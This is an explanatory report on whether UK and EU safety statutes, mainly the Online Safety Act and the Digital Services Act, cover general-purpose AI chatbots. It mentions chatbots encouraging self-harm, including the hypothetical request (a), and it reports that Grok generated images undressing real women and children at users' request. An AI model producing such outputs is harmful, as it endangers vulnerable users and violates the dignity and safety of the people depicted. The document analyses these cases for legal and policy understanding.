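# How Safety Regulators Decide Whether General-Purpose AI Falls Within Existing Statutes

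## Regulatory perimeters and why general-purpose AI is hard to place

A regulatory perimeter is the line between the activities, services or products that a statute covers and those it does not. A regulator can demand a risk assessment, refuse a licence or issue a fine inside the perimeter, but can do little more than publish warnings outside it. The term is used mostly in financial regulation, but every safety statute has a perimeter because it has to define what it applies to.

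General-purpose AI means systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, that can do many kinds of task and were not built for a single regulated use. People ask them questions that they might otherwise take to a doctor, a search engine, a financial adviser or a friend. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that two thirds of adults use them and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship. Legislators drafted most of the statutes that might apply before chatbots were in common use, with social media posts, search results, human advisers and medical instruments in mind. Regulators now have to decide whether chatbots fit those statutes' definitions, and the results can look odd. For example, a chatbot that interacts only with its own user can fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act, while the European Commission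 has designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Who draws the line, and who can move it

The legislature sets the regulatory perimeter when it writes the statute. The regulator decides whether a particular firm or product fits the statute's wording, and often publishes its interpretation so that firms know whether they are covered. It cannot change the perimeter itself, even if it dislikes the result. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps a public list of problems at the edge of its remit, with 29 entries in the March 2026 version. One concerns investment consultants, who influence how pension funds and other large investors place their money. The competition authority recommended in 2018 that the FCA should supervise them, and the FCA still agrees. But in May 2025 the government announced that it no longer planned to legislate, so they remain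 outside the perimeter. Ofcom is in the same position on online safety, and explained in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that any change to its powers would be a matter for government and Parliament.

A legislature can delegate the power to change what a statute covers, so a change does not always require a new Act. Under the Childcare Act 2006, a minister can exempt kinds of childminding from registration by order, according to the Department for Children, Schools and Families' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Childcare (Exemptions from Registration) Order 2010* (2010). In the United States, Congress sometimes gives this power to the agency itself. Its 2009 tobacco statute let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extend its authority to other tobacco products by rule, and the FDA did so for e-cigarettes in 2016. In British financial regulation, the minister and the regulator discuss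 the perimeter at an annual meeting. In April 2026, the FCA's chief executive raised AI at this meeting, and the minister agreed that the Treasury and the FCA should work together to understand its effect on the perimeter (HM Treasury, 2026). This agreement did not include a commitment to legislate.

Courts settle disputes over the regulatory perimeter, and sometimes they do much to define it. UK legislation contains no complete definition of insurance, so rulings on particular contracts help determine how far the FCA's authority extends. The FCA has found products sold as warranties or service contracts that it considers to be insurance. A seller who disagrees can argue otherwise in court.

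### Four kinds of test

Statutory definitions vary widely in wording, but those that matter for chatbots mostly depend on one of four facts: where content comes from, what a service does, what activity a person carries on, or what use a maker intends for a product.

Whether a law covers an online service can depend on who produces its content. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a "user-to-user service" as an internet service on which one user may encounter another user's content. A newspaper's website meets this definition if readers can see each other's comments on its articles. However, Schedule 1 exempts services whose users can only comment on or review the provider's own content, share those comments, and react with likes, emojis, votes or ratings. The law firm Bristows gives newspaper comment sections as its example in *Scope of the Online Safety Act*. A newspaper would lose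 the exemption if it opened a forum where readers could start their own threads.

Uber's legal classification depended on what its service did. In 2014 an association of taxi drivers in Barcelona sued the company, whose drivers had no taxi licences. The Spanish court needed to know whether Uber provided transport or an "information society service", an EU category for online services that enjoys some protection from national licensing rules. In *Asociación Profesional Elite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that Uber's app connected drivers with passengers but found that Uber's service went further. Neither drivers nor passengers could do without the app, and Uber had decisive influence over the conditions under which the drivers worked. The court therefore treated the app as part of a larger service whose main component was transport,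 which each EU country could regulate as transport.

Other statutes attach to a person's activity. In England, according to the government's guide *Become a childminder or nanny (England)*, anyone who looks after children under eight for more than two hours a day, for payment in money or in kind, must register as a childminder. Nannies and tutors do not have to, and neither do babysitters who work between 6 p.m. and 2 a.m. The same child may face much the same risks in each case, but whether the adult must register depends on the arrangement under which they work.

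The last kind of test concerns a product's purpose. In US law, for example, ordinary shampoo is a cosmetic because its intended use is to clean hair. Antidandruff shampoo is both a cosmetic and a drug because it is also intended to treat dandruff, which counts as a disease. The FDA's *Is It a Cosmetic, a Drug, or Both?* lists evidence of intended use, including the maker's claims on labels and in advertising, what buyers expect the product to do, and ingredients with a well-known therapeutic use, such as fluoride in toothpaste. The classification matters because a drug generally needs FDA approval before sale or has to conform to a published standard for its type, while most cosmetics need no approval.

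The shampoo and the taxi app also show two ways to classify something that fits more than one category. The FDA applies both sets of rules to an antidandruff shampoo and refuses to recognise "cosmeceutical" as a category in between. The Court of Justice of the European Union identified the main component of Uber's service and classified the whole service accordingly. Regulators could take either approach to a chatbot that writes, searches, draws and advises, and the results can differ.

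A deeper difficulty is that all four tests work best on things that don't change. The label on a bottle of shampoo is the same for every buyer, and a comment section serves the same function every day. A general-purpose assistant's function depends on what the user types next, so a regulator who wants to know what it does, or what it is for, gets a different answer depending on which conversation they look at.

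### The features that matter

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. In the simplest case, the chatbot answers a user's question using only the model, without consulting a website or involving another person. The reply may never have existed before, so the source of its content is hard to identify.

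With live web search, the software sends queries, fetches pages and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. In its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Ofcom gave the example of a tool that answers a health question with live results from health advice websites and patient forums. Answers produced with and without search can look nearly alike. Many assistants also determine when to search, so the same question may trigger a search one time and not the next. That could matter a good deal for any test that depends on what a service does.

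Ofcom's letter describes two more features that involve other people. Some services let users share the chatbot's output or talk to it in a group chat, so others encounter what would otherwise be a private exchange. Some let users create characters by writing a persona for the chatbot to play and submitting it to a library, where strangers can talk to it. The resulting content comes from both the user, who writes the description, and the model, which writes all the character's dialogue. Ofcom sent the letter soon after learning that users of one such platform had created "virtual clones" of real people, including dead children.

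Image generation matters partly because legislators often write separate rules for particular kinds of images, especially pornography. It also matters because generated images can spread easily. Users can post them immediately, while few people republish a long conversation with a chatbot.

The newest of these features is the ability to act for the user. "Agentic" AI carries out tasks within goals that the user has set, and a review for the FCA found growing demand for it in personal finance, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. Statutes that regulate an activity assume that some person carries it on. When software compares the products and places the order, that person could be the user, the company that built the assistant or the firm on the other side of the transaction.

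A company can add or remove most of these features in a software update, so a product may cross a regulatory perimeter overnight while keeping the same name and without most users noticing.

### Reading too narrowly and reading too widely

American tobacco law provides examples of both mistakes. In 1996 the FDA, which had previously denied having any authority over tobacco, declared nicotine a drug and cigarettes devices for delivering it. The statute defined drugs and devices partly as articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency reasoned that manufacturers must intend a product's effects when everyone can foresee them and most customers buy the product for them. The tobacco companies replied that "intended" refers only to what a seller claims for a product, and nobody was selling cigarettes as medicine.

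In *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), a majority of the US Supreme Court left that argument about "intended" unresolved and ruled against the agency on other grounds. Under the statute, a device must be safe and effective for its intended use, and the FDA had itself documented that tobacco was dangerous and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If cigarettes were devices, the agency would have had to take them off the market, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed tobacco would stay on sale. The seriousness of the harm could not make up for the agency's lack of authority. The FDA lost even though courts at that time generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that deference in 2024, so an American agency now has less legal support for an ambitious reading.

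The Brown & Williamson case shows that a regulator who stretches a definition must apply the whole statute, including duties that make no sense for the new product. It also shows that a gap in authority can last for years. Congress did not give the FDA explicit authority over tobacco until 2009, nine years after the ruling, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*.

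Then the new definition turned out to be too narrow. It covered only products with nicotine "made or derived from tobacco", so some e-cigarette makers switched to the same chemical from other sources. Congress closed the gap in March 2022 by extending the definition to nicotine from any source. According to the FDA (2022), the amendment clarified the agency's authority over these products. According to the FDA (2023), the amendment granted that authority, and the agency's earlier authority covered only tobacco-derived nicotine. The difference matters to a company that sold synthetic nicotine in 2021, because if Congress only clarified the law, the company may already have been breaking it.

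Childminding is an example of the opposite error. From 1968, people who minded children "for reward" had to register, but Parliament never defined reward. Local authorities each interpreted it for themselves, so the same favour might be lawful in one town but not in the next. The schools inspectorate, Ofsted, took over in 2001, sought legal advice and settled on "goods, services or money". On that reading, two friends who took turns to mind each other's children were each working for reward. In 2009 inspectors called on two detective constables who shared a job and did this. Nursery World's *Row over ban on shared care prompts review of Childcare Act interpretation* reported that a petition in their support soon had 9,770 signatures.

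The Department for Children, Schools and Families concluded that Ofsted had read the word much more widely than the government intended, and in 2010 a minister exempted unpaid arrangements between friends. The department estimated that registering and inspecting all such arrangements could cost up to £216 million, but that figure is uncertain. It came from a survey that included children up to 14, well past the age at which registration stopped mattering, and the department could not tell how many of the families had needed to register. There was also a case for the wide reading. Registered childminders underwent criminal record checks and friends did not, and the public consultation split 128 to 127.

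Reading a statute too narrowly leaves people exposed to chatbot harms that no regulator can act on. Ofcom has noted reports of chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves or to take their own lives. If regulators read it too widely, duties written for social networks or medical devices would fall on translation tools, coding assistants and customer-service bots that no legislator had in mind, and their makers could not tell in advance which of them the regulator would pursue. The people harmed by a gap in regulation can usually be identified, whereas the burden of overreach is spread across many firms and seldom makes the news, so public pressure may well favour wide readings. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, records that some critics of the UK Act think it threatens free expression and privacy, while others want it strengthened to deal with AI.

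### One assistant, five requests

We can compare the statutes by applying them to one imaginary product. A company offers a general-purpose assistant under one name and markets it as a helper for everyday questions, without mentioning investment or medicine. The assistant can search the web, generate images and read photographs. One user makes five requests of it. The company, model and marketing stay the same, and only the request, how the software answers it and where the answer goes vary.

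- (a) In a private conversation, the user writes about wanting to hurt themselves, and the assistant encourages it. The reply comes from the model alone and nobody else sees it.
- (b) The user asks a health question. The assistant searches the web, reads several pages and writes an answer from them.
- (c) The user asks for an image. The assistant generates it, and the user posts it on a social network.
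- (d) The user asks which fund they should buy, and the assistant names one. The request is a realistic one: in the FCA's research, as Scottish Financial News reported, more than a quarter of UK consumers already trusted large language models for financial guidance.
- (e) The user uploads a photograph of a mole and asks whether it looks cancerous. The assistant gives an opinion.

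## Chatbots under the UK Online Safety Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, nearly a year after the release of ChatGPT, but the Act has no category for chatbots. It places duties on three kinds of internet service: those on which users can encounter each other's content, those that include a search engine, and those that publish pornography. The Act covers a chatbot only if it belongs to at least one of these kinds. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, the law lecturer Cody Rei-Anderson (2026) thinks "loophole" is too mild a word for this gap. Legislators designed the Act to limit the spread of content, but a conversation with a chatbot can be harmful without spreading.

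Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service can have links with the UK even if the company is based elsewhere. It has these links if it has a significant number of UK users or treats them as a target market. A user-to-user or search service also has them if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

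### Three routes into the Act

Under section 3, a chatbot is a user-to-user service if it has a feature that lets users encounter each other's content. It doesn't matter whether anyone shares anything or how small a part of the service the shared content is, so an assistant with a rarely used group chat still qualifies. A standalone chatbot that interacts only with its own user does not qualify, because there is no second user. The company's own bot does not count as one, since under the Act a bot is a user only if the provider does not control it.

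Whether a chatbot counts as a search service depends on section 229 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, under which a search engine must let a person search more than one website or database. An airline's help bot that searches only the airline's own website is therefore not covered, while an assistant that reads the open web appears to be. Ofcom took that view in its open letter of November 2024, telling companies that a generative AI tool is a search service if it gives users live results from the internet, or if it changes or adds to the results of an existing search engine. According to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, a service that both searches the web and lets users share content has the duties of both categories.

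Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers pornography that a provider itself publishes or displays, and here the drafters did have generative AI in mind. The definition includes pornographic content that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, even if only that user sees it and only for a moment. A private exchange with a chatbot can therefore fall under Part 5 even when no other part of the Act applies. Part 5 excludes content that consists only of text, so it does not cover a chatbot that writes erotica but cannot make pictures, video or audio.

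Part 5 mainly requires the provider to check ages by a method that is "highly effective" at telling whether a user is a child, so that children cannot normally encounter pornography. The provider can still generate it for adults. A company can also avoid Part 5 by preventing its tool from producing pornography, and the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, cites guidance in which Ofcom accepts safeguards such as keyword blockers. That fits the Act, which applies where pornographic content "is published or displayed", not wherever a model could produce it. However, Part 5 sets no minimum amount, so a company whose blocker regularly lets images through would have a much weaker claim to be outside it.

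In December 2025 Ofcom combined the three routes, saying that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if its users can interact with it but not with each other, it doesn't search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot must meet all three conditions to fall outside the Act. Most of the best-known assistants fail at least the second, since, as Rei-Anderson notes, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have all been able to search the web for some time. On Ofcom's reading, which does not bind a court, the Act therefore covers many of the products people use, despite the common claim that it does not cover chatbots.

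### Regulated services with unregulated answers

Much of what a chatbot writes falls outside the Act's duties on illegal content and the protection of children. These duties apply only to user-generated content on user-to-user services and search content on search services. Ofcom (2026) stated on 3 February that a reply in a one-to-one chat is outside these duties if it involves no web search and no sharing with other users, even if the chatbot itself is a regulated service.

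Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines content as user-generated if a user generated, uploaded or shared it on the service and another user can encounter it there. If someone uses software to generate or post content, the Act treats the content as theirs, so posting an AI-generated picture on a social network is treated the same as posting a photograph. A bot can also count as a user itself if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and it is not controlled by the service's provider or anyone acting on its behalf. For example, an independent developer's bot that replies to strangers' posts would qualify.

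Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, concludes that the output of accounts a provider controls, including a social network's own chatbot, is not user-generated content, whether software or employees run them. Section 55 classes material that a provider publishes with an automated tool as "provider content", alongside a newspaper's own articles. Oddly, if a social network's in-house assistant and an outsider's bot sent the same user the same message encouraging an eating disorder, the network would have duties about the outsider's message but, on this reading, none about its own, though it has far more control over its own.

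The provider's bot can still produce user-generated content when a user directs it. If a user asks the assistant for a picture and it appears in a public thread, the user has arguably applied an automated tool to generate content that others can see. Winston Taylor reads the provision this way, and stresses that the test is who applies the tool, not who controls it. Other parts of the Act support this reading. Content that could be both the user's and the provider's is treated as the user's, and under section 236, user-generated content does not lose that status just because the provider's algorithm publishes it. On this reading, the provider's bot is most clearly outside the duties when it acts without being asked, or when only the person asking can see the answer.

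Chatbot characters are harder to classify. Ofcom asserted in its open letter that when one user creates a character that others can talk to, anything the character writes is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson calls this "questionable", because what passes between a person and a bot in a private chat would probably never reach another user. Ofcom could reply that if the character's creator counts as generating its lines by means of an automated tool, then the person in the chat is "another user" who encounters them, and the definition is met. The weak point in this reply is the claim that the creator "generated" the lines. The creator may have written one paragraph of description a year ago and never looked at it again, while the company's model produces every sentence in response to somebody the creator has never met. Ofcom's reading is possible, but a company could contest it. Without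 that reading, most of the dialogue on character platforms would fall outside the illegal content duties.

Search content has a wider definition, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the content. Section 57, in Part 3 of the Act (*Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*), covers whatever a user may encounter in search results or by clicking on them, apart from paid advertisements and the work of recognised news publishers. Search results are what the user gets "by operation of the search engine" in response to a search request. Winston Taylor points out that this wording doesn't limit results to copies of other people's pages. A summary that a model writes from five websites could therefore be search content in its own right.

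Rei-Anderson has two doubts about this. First, he argues that the definition covers at most what the chatbot finds through search, which would leave out the parts of an answer that come from the model. A single sentence can mix a retrieved fact with a claim from the model, and the Act has no rule for separating them. Second, he questions whether there are any "search results" at all, since the Act requires a search request "made by the user" and the chatbot does the searching. This doubt seems weaker, because section 57 says that a person can search "by any means", including speech and images, and somebody who asks an assistant for today's news has made a request in any ordinary sense. It is harder to say that the user has made a search request when they ask a general question and the software decides, without telling them, to look something up.

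### Crimes without a culprit

Even regulated content triggers the Act's illegal content duties only if it amounts to a criminal offence. Many offences require a state of mind, such as an intention to cause harm, and a language model has no state of mind that a criminal court would recognise. Under section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content from a bot can still amount to an offence, but if the offence requires intention, someone's intention must still be established.

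The Act has a provision on whether a bot's actions can be ascribed to its provider or its user, although Winston Taylor says the Act does not expressly deal with this. Section 192, in Part 11 (*Supplementary and general*), sets out how companies must judge whether content is illegal. To treat content as illegal, they must have reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. For a bot's output, they apply this test to the person who may be assumed to control the bot, or to the actual controller if they know who that is.

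This works well for a fraudster who runs a thousand fake accounts, because the fraudster controls the bots and means to deceive, so the messages are illegal content. A general-purpose assistant fits badly. If the user is the controller, a person in distress whom the assistant encourages to hurt themselves would have to be the one with the criminal intention. If the company is the controller, it probably never intended that reply and may have trained the model to avoid it. Winston Taylor makes the related point that intention is easier to infer for bots that follow fixed rules, because their output is more predictable.

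Under section 59, content can also be illegal because possessing or viewing it is an offence. Ofcom noted in its February statement that possessing sexual images of children is illegal whether or not a machine made them. A company can recognise such an image without working out what anyone meant by it, so the Act is easier to apply to image generators' output than to chatbots' replies.

### Requests (a), (b) and (c)

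The hypothetical assistant can search the web, so on Ofcom's reading it is a regulated search service. If it can generate pornographic images, Part 5 of the Act applies as well.

Request (a), the conversation about self-harm, is nonetheless outside the duties. The model wrote the encouraging reply without searching, so the reply is not search content. Assuming that the assistant has no way to share chats, no other user can encounter the reply, so it is not user-generated content. It is not pornography either. This result is uncomfortable because the Act's definition of harm fits the case closely. Section 234 includes harm that arises when content leads people to injure themselves, and cumulative harm from content that someone encounters repeatedly. If the assistant had run a web search and found the same encouragement on a forum, the company would have had duties about it.

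Request (b), the health question, is close to Ofcom's own example of a chatbot acting as a search service. The pages that the assistant finds are search content, and its written answer probably is too. But this gives the user limited protection, because the company's duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, and an answer that gets a dosage wrong will seldom be either when an adult asks. Section 59 also excludes offences about services performed by unqualified people from the definition of illegal content, unless they are priority offences under the Act. Ofcom could act over a search tool that leads people to illegal material, but inaccurate medical information is mostly outside its remit.

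The legal status of the image in request (c) depends on whether the user shares it. While only the user can see it, the image falls under the Act only if it is pornographic, in which case the assistant's provider must have checked the user's age. Once the user posts it on a social network, it becomes user-generated content there. Ofcom says in its letter that this is true whether the image came from the platform's own tools or from somewhere else. All the duties about the posted image fall on the social network and none on the company whose model made it, even though that company may be the only one able to prevent many more such images from being made.

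### The Grok investigation

Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, tested that division of responsibility within weeks of Ofcom's explainer. People can use Grok as a standalone service or through its account on the social network X, where it replies to users. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) recounts that in late 2025 users began asking Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and children, and large numbers of the resulting images appeared on X.

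Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and a week later opened a formal investigation into the company that provides it. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns the company's duties to assess the risks of illegal content and protect people in the UK from it, and to assess the risks of content harmful to children and protect them from it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

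On 14 January, before Ofcom had reached a decision, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, or generate images of them in bikinis and underwear in places where that is illegal. It is hard to say how much Ofcom influenced this change, because Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, French prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation, and India's government had issued a formal notice.

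Ofcom had also said that it was considering a case against xAI as the provider of standalone Grok, but on 3 February it announced that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by that service. It distinguished between the service and its output. Images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or other users of the chatbot can see them. If a man asked Grok in a thread on X to undress a colleague in a photograph, X had duties about the resulting image. The illegal content duties did not apply if he made the same request in the standalone service and kept the image to himself, even if xAI's model produced an identical one.

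Even Ofcom's investigation of X concerned the spread of images, not their creation. According to Simmons & Simmons, the offence of creating an intimate image without consent was not yet in force when the case began, and was not among the Act's priority offences. It took effect on 6 February, three days after Ofcom's statement, and also applies to people who request such an image. Users can be prosecuted under it even if they never post the image. But the offence does not turn a private image into user-generated content, so it could not by itself have given Ofcom a case against xAI. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act to AI services.

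Ofcom was still examining whether xAI had complied with the age-check rules in Part 5, which apply because, as Rei-Anderson notes, Grok's terms explicitly allow users to generate pornography. But a finding against xAI on that ground would have little to do with the scandal, because age checks protect children from seeing pornography and do not help a woman whose photograph an adult has altered.

On 14 October 2026 Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to the duties about illegal content. It set aside the duties to protect children without making any finding on them, though it may return to them. Ofcom had found that, under specific conditions, accounts that had not proved their age could still see some pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this once Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case. Nine months after opening the case,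 Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not reached a provisional decision on whether X had broken the law. It said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

Less than a week later, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X was an early example of a company that had changed its behaviour, and that fines were not the only measure of success (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). That fairly describes what happened to the age gates, but whether X's handling of the Grok images complied with the Act remained unresolved.

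### Companion sites and data protection

Three days after it opened the X case, Ofcom opened one against Novi Ltd, a company whose whole business is chatbots. Novi runs Joi.com, where people talk to AI companions. Ofcom (2026) estimated that in late 2025 the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom was concerned that the site's age checks were not good enough to keep children from reaching pornographic content.

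Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites sections 12 and 36, which belong to Part 3, although a companion bot that generates explicit pictures on request is close to what the drafters of Part 5 described. Section 12 contains the duties of user-to-user services to protect children, and section 36 concerns the assessment of whether children are likely to use a service. Ofcom brought the case under its enforcement programme on age checks, which it had extended in July 2025 to services that allow user-generated pornography. Relying on Part 3 implies that Ofcom regards Joi.com as a place where users encounter each other's content, presumably including characters, although it did not explain this when it opened the case. If so, the case could test the disputed reading in Ofcom's 2024 letter. Novi might argue that the pictures come from its own model and are therefore provider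 content, but that would be a poor defence in practice because Part 5 would then require age checks.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could act on Grok without answering any of these questions. On 3 February it opened an investigation into X and xAI. Ofcom described the inquiry as covering Grok's development as well as its use. The ICO is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

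A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anyone posts the altered version, so the ICO could include standalone Grok in its investigation from the start. Rei-Anderson cites the investigation as a reason for the government not to rush into extending the Online Safety Act. The argument is persuasive for deepfakes, but data protection law is a less obvious answer to request (a), because a user who is encouraged to hurt themselves may have a complaint about how the company handled their data, but that is hardly the main problem.

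### Borrowed search engines

Many assistants search the web through another company's index instead of their own. It is unsettled whether such an assistant is a search service, and Winston Taylor treats this as one of the more complex questions about the Act.

The difficulty comes from a sentence in section 229 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, under which a search engine does not count as part of a service if the person who controls it does not control the service's other parts. The obvious purpose is to protect a website that embeds someone else's search box. A chatbot company could claim the same protection by arguing that the search engine belongs to a supplier, that the company has no say in how the supplier ranks pages, and that its product therefore uses a search engine without including one.

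However, the Act describes a search engine by what it allows a person to do, and does not mention an index. Under section 226, the provider of a search service is whoever controls the search engine's operations, which are enabling users to make search requests and generating responses to them. The maker of an AI assistant designs the box where users type, and its model generates the response. The company that supplies the index sees neither the conversation nor the final answer. On this view, the maker controls both operations, and the other company's index is only a component.

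The second reading seems better for an assistant that composes its own answers, and it matches Ofcom's letter, which made no exception for tools that rely on another company's results. It also puts the duties on the only company that could fulfil them. The first reading is stronger for a simple chatbot that passes on a supplier's list of links unchanged. Most products fall between these two cases, and the answer may depend on contracts and software that the public cannot inspect. This matters because the Act covers a standalone assistant with no sharing features and no pornography only if it counts as a search service. Under the first reading, two assistants that look identical to users could have different legal duties because one company built its own index and the other uses another company's.

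### Private chats that become public

Many chatbots let a user publish a conversation or send a link to it. Once other users can read the conversation on the service, it has clearly been shared there, so the rules on user-generated content apply. It is less clear whether they apply to conversations that nobody has shared yet.

Section 3 clearly classifies a chatbot as a user-to-user service as soon as it has a share button, because the ability to share is enough. Section 55, which defines regulated content, has no equivalent sentence. It refers to content that "may be encountered" by another user, which could mean anything the user can share or only what others can already reach.

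Ofcom's February statement uses both versions. The main text treats a chatbot's images as in scope if they "can be shared with other users of the chatbot", while a note at the end describes user-generated content as content "shared by users with each other". The answer to request (a) depends on which version applies. If content only has to be shareable, adding a share button to the imaginary assistant could bring every private conversation on it under the duties, including the one about self-harm. If content must actually be shared, the reply remains unregulated until the user shares it.

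The narrower version is easier to defend. Parliament wrote an express rule about unused sharing features for services but did not repeat it for content, which suggests that it meant the two tests to differ. The wide version would also require companies to look for illegal material in conversations that users believe are private, and Rei-Anderson warns that such monitoring could compromise users' privacy. The practical argument for the wide version is that a company that can act only after publication will often act too late.

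Sometimes the company, rather than the user, makes a conversation public. Winston Taylor gives the example of Meta, which made conversations with its Meta AI assistant public, and concludes that other users could then encounter them whether or not the people who wrote them had intended it. The user's own messages are then user-generated content, because the user wrote them and others can read them. The status of the assistant's replies is less certain. If the user generated them by applying an automated tool, they are user-generated content too. If they are the company's words, published by the company, they are provider content, and the user's messages would be regulated but the replies in the same conversation would not.

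## ChatGPT as a search engine under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's nearest counterpart to the Online Safety Act. Its text dates from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The preamble lists chatbots, telephone numbers and email as ways for customers to contact a company, but the Act has no category for general-purpose AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, nonetheless brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules in August 2026 by classifying it as a search engine. Whether that classification is right, and how much of ChatGPT it covers, depends largely on a few words in Article 3.

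### Conduits, caches, hosts and search engines

The Act regulates intermediary services, which carry or store information for other people. Article 3 lists three kinds. A "mere conduit" service, such as an internet access provider, transmits information. A "caching" service keeps temporary copies to make transmission more efficient. A "hosting" service, such as cloud storage, stores information that users provide, at their request.

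An online platform is a hosting service that makes stored information available to the public at the user's request, like a social network. EU laws begin with recitals, numbered explanations that guide how courts read the binding articles. In recital 14, the European Parliament and Council explained that information reaches "the public" when a potentially unlimited number of people can easily access it, whether or not anyone does. In recital 13, they excluded from the definition services that publish users' information only as a minor, ancillary feature, such as a newspaper's comment section.

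The Digital Services Act places some duties on every intermediary service, more on hosting services, and more again on online platforms. The heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated as "very large". A service that belongs to several categories has the duties of each.

Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces Article 3(j), which defines an online search engine as "an intermediary service that allows users to input queries" to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language. The query can be on any subject, and the service must return "results in any format" in which users can find information related to the request.

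This definition requires a search engine to be an intermediary service, but the Act's list of intermediary services doesn't mention search engines, and none of the three kinds it lists fits them well. A search engine does more than pass data along, it keeps its index for longer than a cache would, and most of the pages in that index belong to website owners who never asked it to store anything. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, recount that the Council, which represents national governments, had wanted to list search engines separately and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final Act does neither.

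Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines must be hosting services. Search engines store queries to improve and personalise their results, and they argue that users implicitly request this storage by using the service. That reading is strained, since few people think of a query as something they have asked the service to store. The argument is also hard to apply to a search engine that keeps no history. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* reports 22.2 million monthly EU users for the company's search engine, which it designed so that it cannot create a search history for any individual. If a search engine is an intermediary because it stores queries, DuckDuckGo's may not be one.

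The gap has had little practical effect so far. The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in April 2023, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). If no search engine could be an intermediary service, the category defined in Article 3(j) would be empty, and a court would be reluctant to accept that reading. The gap matters more for ChatGPT, because the best argument for leaving it out of the Act depends on what an intermediary is.

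### "Results in any format"

The argument for treating ChatGPT as a search engine is that it meets each part of the definition in Article 3(j). Users can enter queries on any subject, and ChatGPT's search function looks for material across the open web. Some publishers opt out, but the definition requires only that a service search "in principle, all websites", which leaves room for exceptions. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. ChatGPT returns a written answer with links, which fits the definition because results can be "in any format". OpenAI relies partly on other companies' search engines, but Article 3(j) has no equivalent of the British rule about who controls the engine.

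The EU's AI Act of 2024 supports this reading. Its recital 119 treats a chatbot as a possible search engine under the Digital Services Act "to the extent that" it searches in principle all websites, combines the results with its existing knowledge and generates a single output. ChatGPT closely fits this description when search is switched on. But a recital in one law cannot amend another, and the phrase "to the extent that" suggests that a chatbot counts as a search engine only in so far as it performs searches.

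Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argue in *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Commission should look at what a service does, whatever technology it uses. They cite its December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, in which it took a "functional approach" to the word "provider". The decision shows how the Commission reads the Act, but no court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI when they wrote.

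They also cite economic harm to support their reading. Chatbots send publishers far fewer visitors than search engines do, and they argue that such risks should inform what the Act covers because it is "risk-based". This part of the argument is weak because the number of users triggers designation under the Act, and the company assesses its risks afterwards. A regulator that relies on the size of a harm to establish its authority can lose in court, as the FDA did over tobacco.

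### Prompts and custom GPTs

Lorente and Gardhouse think that ChatGPT is a platform as well as a search engine. They first consider prompts, the messages that users type. ChatGPT hosts these because users provide them and OpenAI stores them so that people can return to old conversations. But a platform must also make information available to the public, and private prompts don't meet that requirement. They think that conversations shared by link don't meet it either, because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where strangers could find them.

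Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files, come much closer to meeting the definition. Their creators can publish them in ChatGPT's interface, where any registered user can find and use them. They seem to meet each part of the definition, because the creator has provided information, asked OpenAI to store it and made it available to the public.

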